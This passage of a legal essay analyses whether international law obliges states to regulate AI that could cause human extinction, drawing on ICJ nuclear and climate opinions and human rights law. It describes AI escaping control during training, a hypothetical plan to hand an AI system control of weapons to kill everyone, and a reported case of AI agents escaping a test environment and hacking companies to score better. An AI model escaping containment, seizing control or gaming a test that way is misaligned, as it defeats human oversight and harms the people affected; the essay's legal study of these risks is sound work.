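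The argument for applying precaution beyond the environment is that it was always meant to protect people. The Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns", and its predecessor, the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, links the environment to the right to life. This shows why states wanted to protect the environment, but not that a rule against environmental damage covers every danger to people. Food safety is a better example, because it is a separate subject and the WTO's agreement on it allows precaution. But that agreement only permits governments to restrict a product while the evidence is incomplete, and does not require them to.

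The Human Rights Committee had the same disagreement while drafting General Comment 36. According to its record of 19 October 2018, Olivier de Frouville found the instruction to "pay due regard to" the precautionary approach too weak, and wanted states to "implement" or "comply with" it. Yuval Shany answered that precaution was "a controversial concept in international law" and that several states had objected to its inclusion. De Frouville said he had seen no strong objections and called precaution "a cornerstone of international law".

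Shany preferred not to copy the Rio Declaration, which tells states to apply precaution "according to their capabilities", because that wording might suggest that states could meet their right-to-life duties gradually, as their means allowed. De Frouville then suggested explaining what precaution requires without using the disputed term, but Christof Heyns doubted that this would help unless the Committee also said what states must do. The members kept the phrase "pay due regard".

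The result favours Shany. A government that seriously considers precaution and then decides against it has still paid due regard to it, and the sentence concerns only the environment. De Frouville was right that precaution appears throughout environmental law, but that does not make it a rule about technology in general.

Shany was not opposed to early action, though. Druzin and colleagues quote him as saying at an earlier meeting, in 2016, that states cannot protect life if they wait until "the very last minute" and must deal with the causes of a violation. This suggests a simpler argument for their conclusion. If protecting life already means acting before people die, the duty to protect life may require action on AI whether or not precaution is a general principle of law.

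### A permission or a duty

Lawyers who accept the principle disagree about what it does. The weaker view, which the professors attribute to the former ICJ judge James Crawford, is that it justifies a government's choice to regulate. If a country banned a foreign AI product and the exporting country complained that the ban violated trade law, the first country could cite WTO rulings that let governments act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. That protection is valuable and fairly secure, but it gives nobody a claim against a government that doesn't regulate.

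Druzin and colleagues' argument depends on the stronger view. Their best support is the 2011 deep-sea mining opinion, which made precaution part of the due diligence that states owe when they sponsor mining companies. They also rely on *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess industrial risks properly and to inform the public. The plant in that case used cyanide to process gold and had already had a serious spill. The judges could not be sure how the pollution had affected the family's health, but nobody doubted that cyanide was dangerous.

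The strongest version of the argument would reverse the burden of proof, so that developers had to show that a system was safe. This resembles Shahabuddeen's view that a state needs authorization for acts that could end civilization, and it has the same weakness. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty in question. The three professors admit that the idea lacks sufficient international support, but they call it logical for AI. They propose that no AI product should go on sale until its potential adverse effects are fully understood. Hardly any technology would pass that test, and the test would come too late if a system escaped control during training or while only its developer was using it.

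The American law professor John McGinnis argues against precaution. He says AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity at all, so regulation should wait until governments know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warn that precaution would limit innovation because of exaggerated fears.

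Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, probably the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential disasters whose probability nobody can estimate. His support is a good reply to people who cite him against all AI regulation, but he was recommending a policy, not describing international law. The better reply to McGinnis is that waiting for knowledge works only if the knowledge comes in time. Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when speaking on behalf of small island states during the 1991 climate negotiations.

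### How near and how likely a threat must be

A government would probably cite *Osman v. United Kingdom*, in which the European Court applied a test of "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997) concerned a danger more like AI. People living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review the extension of its licence. They lost because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a danger that was specific, grave and, above all, imminent. The case was about access to a court, not the right to life, but a government could use the same reasoning against people who fear an accident that has never happened.

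Druzin and colleagues reply that the duty to protect life extends beyond cases like *Osman*. The European Court has applied it to a rubbish tip, a reservoir and mudslides, so the threat can come from a natural process, and the state need not be able to identify particular victims beforehand. General Comment 36 refers to "reasonably foreseeable" threats and does not require them to be imminent.

They also cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee about rising seas. The Committee considered dangers ten to fifteen years away and found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes and culture. But it found no violation of the right to life, partly because ten to fifteen years left time for protective measures. The case shows that a distant threat can be the subject of a complaint, but governments can also use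 it to argue that such a threat is not enough to violate the right to life.

In both the rubbish tip and the mudslide cases, specialists had warned the authorities about a familiar physical danger in a particular place. Nobody has seen an AI system cause a disaster on the scale of extinction, so a claimant would have to rely on expert judgement about a new kind of danger.

The British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. A government that has said this publicly can hardly claim that it could not foresee the danger. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable steps, or that the danger was too remote to require more.

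### A one per cent risk to eight billion people

Suppose a company is about to train an AI system, and everyone agrees that it has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people within the next ten years. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

Under *Osman*, the risk is probably "real" but hardly "immediate", because nothing indicates when the disaster would happen. Under General Comment 36, the risk is reasonably foreseeable, since an event can be foreseeable without being probable, and here everyone accepts the figure for the risk. The state would therefore have to take reasonable measures. It could not plead uncertainty, so the precautionary principle would add nothing to that duty.

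Now suppose that half of the experts put the risk at 2 per cent and the other half at zero. If both groups are equally credible, the average is still 1 per cent and the expected deaths are still 80 million. But the legal position is quite different, because the government can now argue that nobody has established a threat, and the claimant has to rely on precaution, whose legal status is in doubt. The real disagreement over AI looks much more like this second case.

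Expected deaths are an even worse guide to legal duty when probabilities are very small. The methane explosion at a rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* killed 39 people. If officials had known there was an even chance of the explosion, they would have faced about 20 expected deaths. A one-in-400-million chance of human extinction also amounts to 20 expected deaths. The danger at the tip clearly created a legal duty, but no court would find one based on a one-in-400-million chance, which nobody could measure.

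Courts have good reasons not to rely on expected deaths alone. Anyone can make an imaginary danger look enormous by multiplying a made-up probability by eight billion, and judges cannot check the probability. But their caution has a drawback when a disaster cannot happen twice. Society learned from the rubbish tip, and the victims' families could go to court. Nobody could do either after extinction, so a legal test for this danger has to work before any harm occurs.

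The probability also affects how much the law can demand, because states do not have to accept disproportionate burdens. Suppose a safety rule halves the 1 per cent risk but delays medicines that would have saved five million people. The rule prevents 40 million expected deaths, so it is easy to justify. If the true risk is only 0.01 per cent, the same rule prevents 400,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the delay causes. McGinnis and Druzin disagree largely because they would put different numbers into this calculation, or because Druzin would act without making it. The Court declined to quantify such risks in 1996.

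### The Court's 2025 opinion on climate change

In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the Court what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. The Court's reply of 23 July 2025, which appears in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), is the newest major authority on a global danger. It was only the Court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion, according to the American Society of International Law. In paragraph 456 the judges called the questions "an existential problem of planetary proportions", as A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* reports.

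The central duty is to prevent significant harm to the environment. It goes back to a case about a Canadian smelter whose fumes drifted into the United States. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause such injury, at least if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". During the climate proceedings, some states argued that the duty still covered only direct harm from one country to another. The Court disagreed in paragraph 134 of its climate opinion, where it quoted the passage on the environment from its 1996 opinion and concluded that the duty also applies to global problems. That passage may therefore matter more to AI than anything in the 1996 opinion about weapons.

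As in General Comment 36, the standard is due diligence, so a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm. Under paragraph 275, the risk combines how probable or foreseeable the harm is with how severe it would be, and a state must do more as either increases. This suits the worked example much better than *Osman* does, because a danger to everyone's life can count heavily even if not imminent. But the judges gave no formula, so a court would still have to decide how far extreme severity makes up for low probability.

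The Court also said, in paragraph 282, that a state's measures must regulate both public and private operators and that the state must monitor and enforce those measures. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) concludes that inadequate regulation of private actors may breach a state's obligations. General Comment 36 contains a similar idea, but the Court's version is part of customary international law, so it also binds states outside the Covenant, such as China.

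In paragraph 161, the Court listed the "precautionary approach or principle" among the guiding principles for interpreting and applying other rules. It added in paragraph 178 that, within the climate treaties, such principles are not obligations in their own right. This weakens the second step of Druzin's argument, because a guide to interpretation cannot by itself create a duty to regulate AI. It helps the third step, because precaution can influence how much a state's existing duty to protect life or prevent harm requires when the science is uncertain.

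The Court counted human rights treaties among the most directly relevant law, and cited *Billy v. Australia* among the decisions that link human rights to the environment. It did not have to interpret the right to life in light of the law of war, as it had in 1996, and the same would be true in a case about commercial AI in peacetime.

Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* points out that states owe the duty of prevention to the international community as a whole. A country could therefore complain without showing that it had suffered more than others, which would matter for a danger that threatens everyone equally. It would still need a court with jurisdiction, which the Marshall Islands could not find for six of its nine cases.

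### What climate science gave the Court

The states in the climate case largely agreed on the science, though they disagreed about much of the law. They accepted the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that reviews climate research, as the best available. The Court could therefore call the risk "indisputably established" and set a "stringent" standard for all states without examining each one. In paragraph 283 it explained that due diligence requires more when there is generally recognized evidence that significant harm is highly probable. Much of the harm was already visible in rising seas and heatwaves.

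AI has nothing quite like this. The nearest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report found that some experts think losing control of AI is implausible, while others think it is likely. A claimant could use that finding to show that the danger is plausible, but not that it is highly probable. Such evidence would not be enough to extend the stringent standard for climate change to AI.

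Governments must still act when there is no consensus, because the Court also said in paragraph 283 that states must "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess how likely and serious a harm is. For AI, that could mean testing the most capable systems, requiring companies to report what they find, and inspecting their work. These measures make sense even if the danger turns out to be small, because governments would need them to find that out. The Court expects more from states with greater resources, so the claim would be strongest against the countries where the leading companies are based.

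A bigger obstacle is that the duty still protects only the environment. An AI system that poisoned the atmosphere would clearly harm the environment, but one that killed everyone through their own weapons or hospitals might not.

A lawyer could try to get around this with the *Corfu Channel* case, which the Court cited in 2025 as one of the sources of the duty. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters killed more than forty British sailors. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. It said that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". That rule isn't limited to the environment, but it requires the state to know about the acts, and a government today knows only that some experts fear what a company is building.

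The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities fit AI better. They cover harm to people and property as well as the environment, and they expressly include activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", such as the 1 per cent example. But states have never turned the draft into a treaty, and it applies only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. A government could dispute whether software that acts through computer networks meets that condition.

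The Court also recognized a customary duty to cooperate. It reasoned in paragraph 141 that uncoordinated efforts by individual states may not achieve much. That is also true of AI, because a country that restrains its own companies may fall behind others. If the duty extended to AI, states would have to exchange information and make a genuine attempt to agree on common rules. This would demand less than the nuclear disarmament duty, which obliges states to reach a result. But the Court described the duty as one to cooperate for the protection of the environment, so it has the same limit as the duty of prevention.

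### What other scholars have claimed

Lawyers were discussing the problem long before the climate opinion. In *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2016), Castel and Castel proposed treating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) as the common heritage of mankind, like the deep seabed. No state may claim the seabed, and companies need a licence from an international authority to work there. They cited the 1996 opinion only in a footnote on weapons.

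The Castels doubted that a ban would work, because they thought history showed that blocking research was futile and that powerful states would want the economic advantage. They preferred joint international research, along the lines of the International Space Station. All of this was a proposal for new law. States agreed by treaty to share the seabed, which belonged to nobody, but they have made no such agreement about AI, which companies own and develop inside national borders. The Castels' paper is therefore evidence that lawyers saw the danger early, but it does not support the claim that states already have a duty to regulate AI.

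Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, introduced a collection of articles on AI and the right to life. She found much writing on AI and human rights but no in-depth research on how AI affects the right to life. She called for multilateral regulation, but she did not argue that existing law requires states to prevent extinction. The collection deals with more immediate subjects, such as humanitarian aid and objects falling from space. Shany contributed an article on autonomous weapons.

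Jon Truby of the National University of Singapore comes closer to Druzin's position. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the university's Centre for International Law, reports that he argued in *TIME* that due diligence, the prevention of transboundary harm and the protection of life all support coordinated action before a crisis. He wants a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorized channel for communicating with a system that has escaped. Truby relies on largely the same legal sources that the Court used in 2025, but he claims less than Druzin. He uses them as reasons for states to agree on a plan, so he does not have to show that a state without one is already breaking the law.

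## Applying the nuclear rulings to AI developers

Whether building dangerous AI breaks international law depends on who builds it, why, and what they know, as three hypothetical cases show.

In the case of the wartime weapon, a state releases software that spreads through computer networks and chooses its own targets. It wrecks power stations and hospitals as well as army bases. The generals know they cannot recall it or keep it inside the enemy's borders.

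In the risky model case, a company trains a general-purpose AI system in peacetime to sell to businesses. The company's documents say that the system might escape control and cause human extinction. Nobody at the company wants that. The government has read the documents and lets the training go ahead.

In the replacement plan case, the head of a private laboratory announces that AI deserves to replace humanity. The laboratory publishes a plan to give its AI system control of energy, food and weapons production so that the system can kill everyone, and begins to carry out the plan.

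| Question | Wartime weapon | Risky model | Replacement plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific ban? | No general ban on AI-directed weapons | No | No ban on the AI, though murder is a crime everywhere |
| Is there a threat or use of force between states? | Yes | No | No, unless a state directs or adopts the plan |
| Is there an armed conflict? | Yes | No | No, at least at the start |
| Who has a right-to-life duty? | The attacking state, with the law of war as the test | The government, which must take reasonable precautions | The government, which must act against a known plan to kill |
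| Could it be genocide? | Only if the state aims to destroy a protected group | No | Doubtful, because the plan singles out no group |
| Likely result | Unlawful | Depends on how well the government supervises the company | Unlawful for a government that knowingly lets it continue |

### The weapon that its owner cannot contain

No general treaty bans AI-directed weapons. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) affirms that the UN Charter, humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law all apply to autonomous weapons. According to ASIL's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, the resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and mentions the possibility of prohibiting some of these weapons and regulating others. In 1996, by contrast, several treaties already restricted where states could keep and test nuclear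 weapons. If an AI system designed and released a virus, the Biological Weapons Convention would apply because of the virus, regardless of who or what designed it.

The general rules are enough even without a specific ban. Governments usually judge a cyber operation by its effects, so software that destroys power stations and kills patients is a use of force. Even in self-defense, a state may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets.

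The judges hesitated over nuclear weapons in 1996 because some strikes, such as one on a warship far out at sea, might kill few civilians. The generals in this example cannot make that argument, because they know the software will reach hospitals and neutral countries. The 1996 opinion therefore condemns the software more clearly than it condemns a limited nuclear strike. Threatening to release the software would also be unlawful, so the state could not lawfully deter an invasion by announcing that it would release the software in response.

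A real army would probably deny knowing any of this. It might say that its tests showed the software staying inside enemy networks, and a court would then have to decide whether those tests were good enough. Paragraph 65 of General Comment 36 is useful here because, under it, states must consider a new weapon's effect on the right to life while they are still studying and developing it.

### The company that writes down the danger

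The main rules in the 1996 opinion do not cover training an AI model that could end humanity. The UN Charter's ban on force applies to states in their relations with one another, and training a model is not a use of force. The law of war does not apply either, because there is no war. The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding treaty on the risks of AI. Its parties must assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights. The convention does not mention extinction, and it leaves the decision to each government.

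An AI company has no duty under human rights law. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding, state that businesses should avoid harming human rights. The legal question is therefore whether the government has met its duty of due diligence to protect people from foreseeable threats.

The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so whether a government is in breach depends on how it responds to what the company is doing. A government that read the company's documents and did nothing would probably be in breach. One that had independent experts test the model, inspected the company's security and had the power to stop the training might not be, even if a disaster followed.

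If a government laboratory trained the model, however, the state would be responsible for its own conduct. Druzin and colleagues argue that no scientific or military aim could justify a loss of control that ended in extinction. That is true of the outcome, but a court would be judging an earlier decision, made when extinction was only a risk, and would have to decide how large a risk is too large.

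### What developers and governments knew by 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published warnings much like those in the example. Before its stock market listing, it told investors in a filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The 335-page filing has 93 pages of risk factors, including the risk that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

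A company selling shares has to disclose what could hurt investors, and its lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers. Anthropic's IPO filing is therefore good evidence that the danger from AI is foreseeable, but weak evidence that it is likely. An individual's estimate is better evidence of likelihood. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

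A government could answer with other documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's existing models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out" misalignment, meaning goals that differ from what the developer intended.

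A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These reviews would help a government defend its decision to allow the July models. They would help much less with the next generation, because their reassurance depends largely on limits that developers are trying to remove. A government also cannot treat such a review as its own supervision. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, although the company made no redactions.

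The United States could not easily claim that it was unaware developers can lose control of their AI systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 30 September, METR's president testified about such incidents at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" (written statement in Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A claimant would still have to connect an escape that led to hacking with one that could kill everyone.

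The government could also point to precautions. At least three American states have enacted safety laws for the most advanced AI, and under international law these count as measures by the United States.

On 28 July, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes as a request for government help with tools to slow development if necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text. The signatories warn that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace it. Due diligence includes finding out about a danger and preparing for it, so this statement is a reason for governments to start building the tools, even if they could also quote it to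 argue that nobody can blame them for failing to use tools that do not exist.

None of these statements creates customary law, because employees, companies and evaluators are not states. A statement by the leaders of the two main AI powers comes closer, though it was a political commitment and not a treaty. According to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

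This is some evidence of foreseeability, since both leaders treated human control as something that needs protecting, though only for nuclear weapons. It is poor evidence of *opinio juris*, a general belief among states that they are legally bound, because the White House account describes a policy shared by two governments and does not present human control as an existing legal duty.

### The developer who wants AI to replace humanity

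Most governments would use ordinary criminal law to stop the replacement plan. International law matters if a government does not. Under paragraph 21 of General Comment 36, a state must protect people from foreseen threats of murder by criminals, and here the would-be killers have published their intentions. A court might still ask whether the laboratory could carry out the plan. A laboratory with one of the world's most capable models is a threat to everyone's life, whereas local police could deal with a man who had published the same plan but had only a laptop.

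Other states could rely on the *Corfu Channel* rule, which forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory to violate foreign states' rights. The rule is hard to apply to the risky model because the government knows only that an accident is possible. This difficulty does not arise with the replacement plan, since the government knows that somebody on its territory intends to kill the inhabitants of every other country.

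It is harder to say whether the plan is genocide. A prosecutor would argue that anyone who intends to kill all humans also intends to destroy every nation. The defence would answer that the laboratory wants to kill people because they are human, not to destroy any national or religious group "as such". The defence's reading fits the text better, although it has the absurd result that a person who wanted to kill one nation would be guilty of genocide but might not be if they wanted to kill every nation.

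The Genocide Convention covers private individuals as well as officials, makes conspiracy and attempts punishable, and obliges states to prevent the crime. It is one of the few treaties that could apply directly to the head of an AI laboratory before anyone had died.

Extermination, a crime against humanity, fits better than genocide because the victims need not belong to a protected group. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires an attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or an "organization", and lawyers disagree about which private bodies qualify. The United States and China have not joined the court, but it could still have jurisdiction if part of the crime took place in a member state. Any prosecution would have to be for an attempt, since nobody would be left to bring a case if the crime had killed everyone.

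If a state directed the laboratory or adopted the plan as its own, the Charter's ban on force would apply, as would Judge Shahabuddeen's argument that no state can have a right to annihilate mankind. A plan that killed no one could escape all these rules. For example, the developer might expect people to grow so fond of AI companions that they freely stop having children and humanity dies out over two centuries. Neither the 1996 opinion nor General Comment 36 gives people who are never born a right to exist.

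### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

The Court based its description of nuclear weapons on physics. A nuclear explosion releases heat and radiation "by its very nature", no matter who sets it off. An AI model's danger, however, depends on its goals and the systems it can access, so two copies of the same model could pose very different risks.

The Court also defined types of weapon narrowly, holding that the old bans on poison did not cover nuclear arms, although radiation poisons people. By similar reasoning, a system that companies use to write software and check contracts is not a weapon just because it could kill. If an army used the same model to choose targets, the law on weapons would apply to it, even if the model itself had not changed.

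The nuclear rulings also focus on use, which makes sense for a warhead because a missile in its silo harms nobody unless someone fires it or there is an accident. An AI system, however, could escape during training, before anyone has decided to use it. The nearest equivalent in the nuclear texts is the duty in paragraph 66 of General Comment 36 to protect people against the accidental use of weapons of mass destruction. That paragraph would cover certain AI systems if a treaty classed them as weapons of mass destruction, but no treaty does.

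Loss of control does not always excuse the person who lost it. The generals in the first example did not choose each hospital that their software attacked, but they deliberately released software they knew they could not control. If a system escapes from a company despite serious precautions, the escape is an accident and probably not a use of force. An accidental escape can still put a government in breach of its duty to protect life if the precautions were poor.

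The law that applies also depends on where the harm occurs. The 1996 opinion leaves aside a state's use of nuclear weapons inside its own borders. Suppose a model escapes in California and shuts down hospitals in Nevada and then in Mexico, killing patients in both places. The Charter's rules on force do not cover the deaths in Nevada, but the Covenant clearly protects people on American territory. The United States disputes that the Covenant protects the patients in Mexico. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held states responsible for serious environmental damage to people abroad from activities on their territory. The opinion supports Mexico's claim by analogy, but it concerned the environment, and the United States has never accepted that court's jurisdiction. Mexico would do better to rely on its own rights as a state under the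 *Corfu Channel* rule.

### Whether a state could plead its own survival

A government might say that it has to build such AI because a rival will otherwise build it first and dominate or destroy the country. It could cite reply E, in which the Court was unable to say whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake.

Reply E applies poorly to AI developers who fear a rival. It concerned "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", and Article 51 of the Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but fear of what a rival may do with a future system is far more remote. Reply E also concerned the use of a weapon, not its development, and it granted no exception.

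A government needs no legal excuse to build AI for its army, since the Court held in 1986 that only rules a state has accepted limit its armaments. It needs an excuse only if racing to build AI has led it to break another duty, such as the duty to protect life. The usual excuse is necessity. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. It may not do so if this would seriously damage an essential interest of other states or of the international community, or if it helped to create the danger.

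A race that could kill everyone damages the essential interests of every other state, and a government that has taken part in the race has helped to create it. The danger would also have to be imminent. In 1997 the Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly because the environmental dangers Hungary feared were uncertain and lay in the future.

Paragraph 67 of General Comment 36 is the most helpful text for the government. In it, the Human Rights Committee accepts that an emergency threatening the life of the nation may affect the "scope of the positive measures" a state must take to protect life. A government could argue that it may supervise its AI companies less strictly during such an emergency. But it would have to show that the emergency exists, and years of competition with a rival do not seem to be one. It would also have to explain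 how a system that nobody can control would help in that emergency.

The case for racing to build AI is weaker than the case for nuclear deterrence. An arsenal can protect its owner without being fired, but an AI system that may escape control endangers its owner as soon as training makes it capable enough. Suppose a government believes that a rival's AI has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the country, and that its own rushed system has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The government might think racing is the better gamble, but it would be imposing the 5 per cent chance on every other country, each with the same right to survive.

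Although the plea of survival does not excuse breaking existing duties, it could block a customary ban on dangerous AI. States' open reliance on deterrence helped stop a customary ban on nuclear weapons from forming. The same could happen with AI if the leading AI states consistently defended racing to develop it as essential to their survival.

Companies cannot invoke self-defence, because under the UN Charter it belongs to states. They do face competitive pressure. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that it must keep releasing models to remain competitive. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by continuing whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone slowed down. This pressure is a good reason for governments to set common limits, and it does not excuse a government that fails to set any.

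### How the Court could be asked about AI

As Verfassungsblog points out, Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that led the campaign for the climate opinion, could not request it alone and had to persuade the General Assembly to do so. The Security Council can also request an opinion, but the United States and China, as permanent members, could probably block a proposal there.

The ICJ's 1996 refusal to advise the World Health Organization (WHO) shows why a specialized agency is a bad choice to ask the general question of whether states may let companies endanger humanity. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but if it asked this question, governments would object that the question belongs to the UN as a whole. An agency might succeed with a question about its own work. The WHO could ask, for example, what states must report to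 it when an AI system has helped someone make a dangerous pathogen.

The remaining route is the General Assembly, where the sponsors would not need the consent of the leading AI states. The Court answered the 1994 nuclear request even though it won only about 64 per cent of the votes cast for or against it. UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* (2023) reports that Vanuatu put forward the climate request with a core group of 17 countries and that the General Assembly adopted it by consensus.

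Sponsors would also benefit from a longer record of General Assembly concern about AI. The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024) notes that the nuclear request followed years of resolutions on disarmament. The Court cited the General Assembly's long-standing interest in the subject when it accepted the request. The resolutions on autonomous weapons are a start, but they concern war.

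The wording would matter a great deal. In 1994 the General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "permitted", which provoked an argument about the *Lotus* case and left out development. The climate request, which appears in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2023), is a better model because it asked what obligations states have and what follows if they cause harm. A question on AI could read:

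> What obligations do states have under international law to protect human life, at home and abroad, from artificial intelligence that public or private bodies develop, test or use? What do those obligations require when qualified experts disagree about the probability of a catastrophe?

This wording covers training as well as use, companies as well as armies, and harm inside a state's own borders. It also includes a direct question about scientific disagreement, which the Court could otherwise avoid by describing only the duties that apply when a danger is well established.

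Even a careful question may not get the answer its sponsors want. Papadaki (2026), writing for the European Society of International Law, discusses Judge Yusuf's complaint that the Court had reformulated the climate question instead of interpreting it. Yusuf thought the General Assembly had specifically asked about the legal consequences when certain states harm more vulnerable ones. Sponsors of an AI request who want the judges to address the countries that host the leading companies should say so in the question.

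The judges would also need facts about the risk from AI, and the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could supply them. The UN Secretary-General sends the Court a dossier with each request and could include the panel's work. If most states accepted the panel's findings, as they accepted the main reports on climate science, the Court would find it harder to avoid the question of risk than it did in 1996.

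Asking the Court for an advisory opinion on AI has risks. The Court might reply that no specific rule on AI exists, and governments would quote that sentence more often than anything it said about general duties. The process is also slow. The nuclear opinion came almost nineteen months after the request, although the General Assembly had asked for it "urgently", and the climate opinion took nearly twenty-eight months. Developers could train several generations of models in that time.

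No one appears to have publicly proposed an advisory opinion on AI and human extinction. The nearest proposals are for a special session of the General Assembly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. An expert panel set up by former presidents of the General Assembly recommended such a session, according to The Millennium Project (2026). The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) announced an open letter in March that also calls for a session on governing AGI. The letter does not ask for a ruling on existing law, but states at such a session could vote to send a question to the Court.
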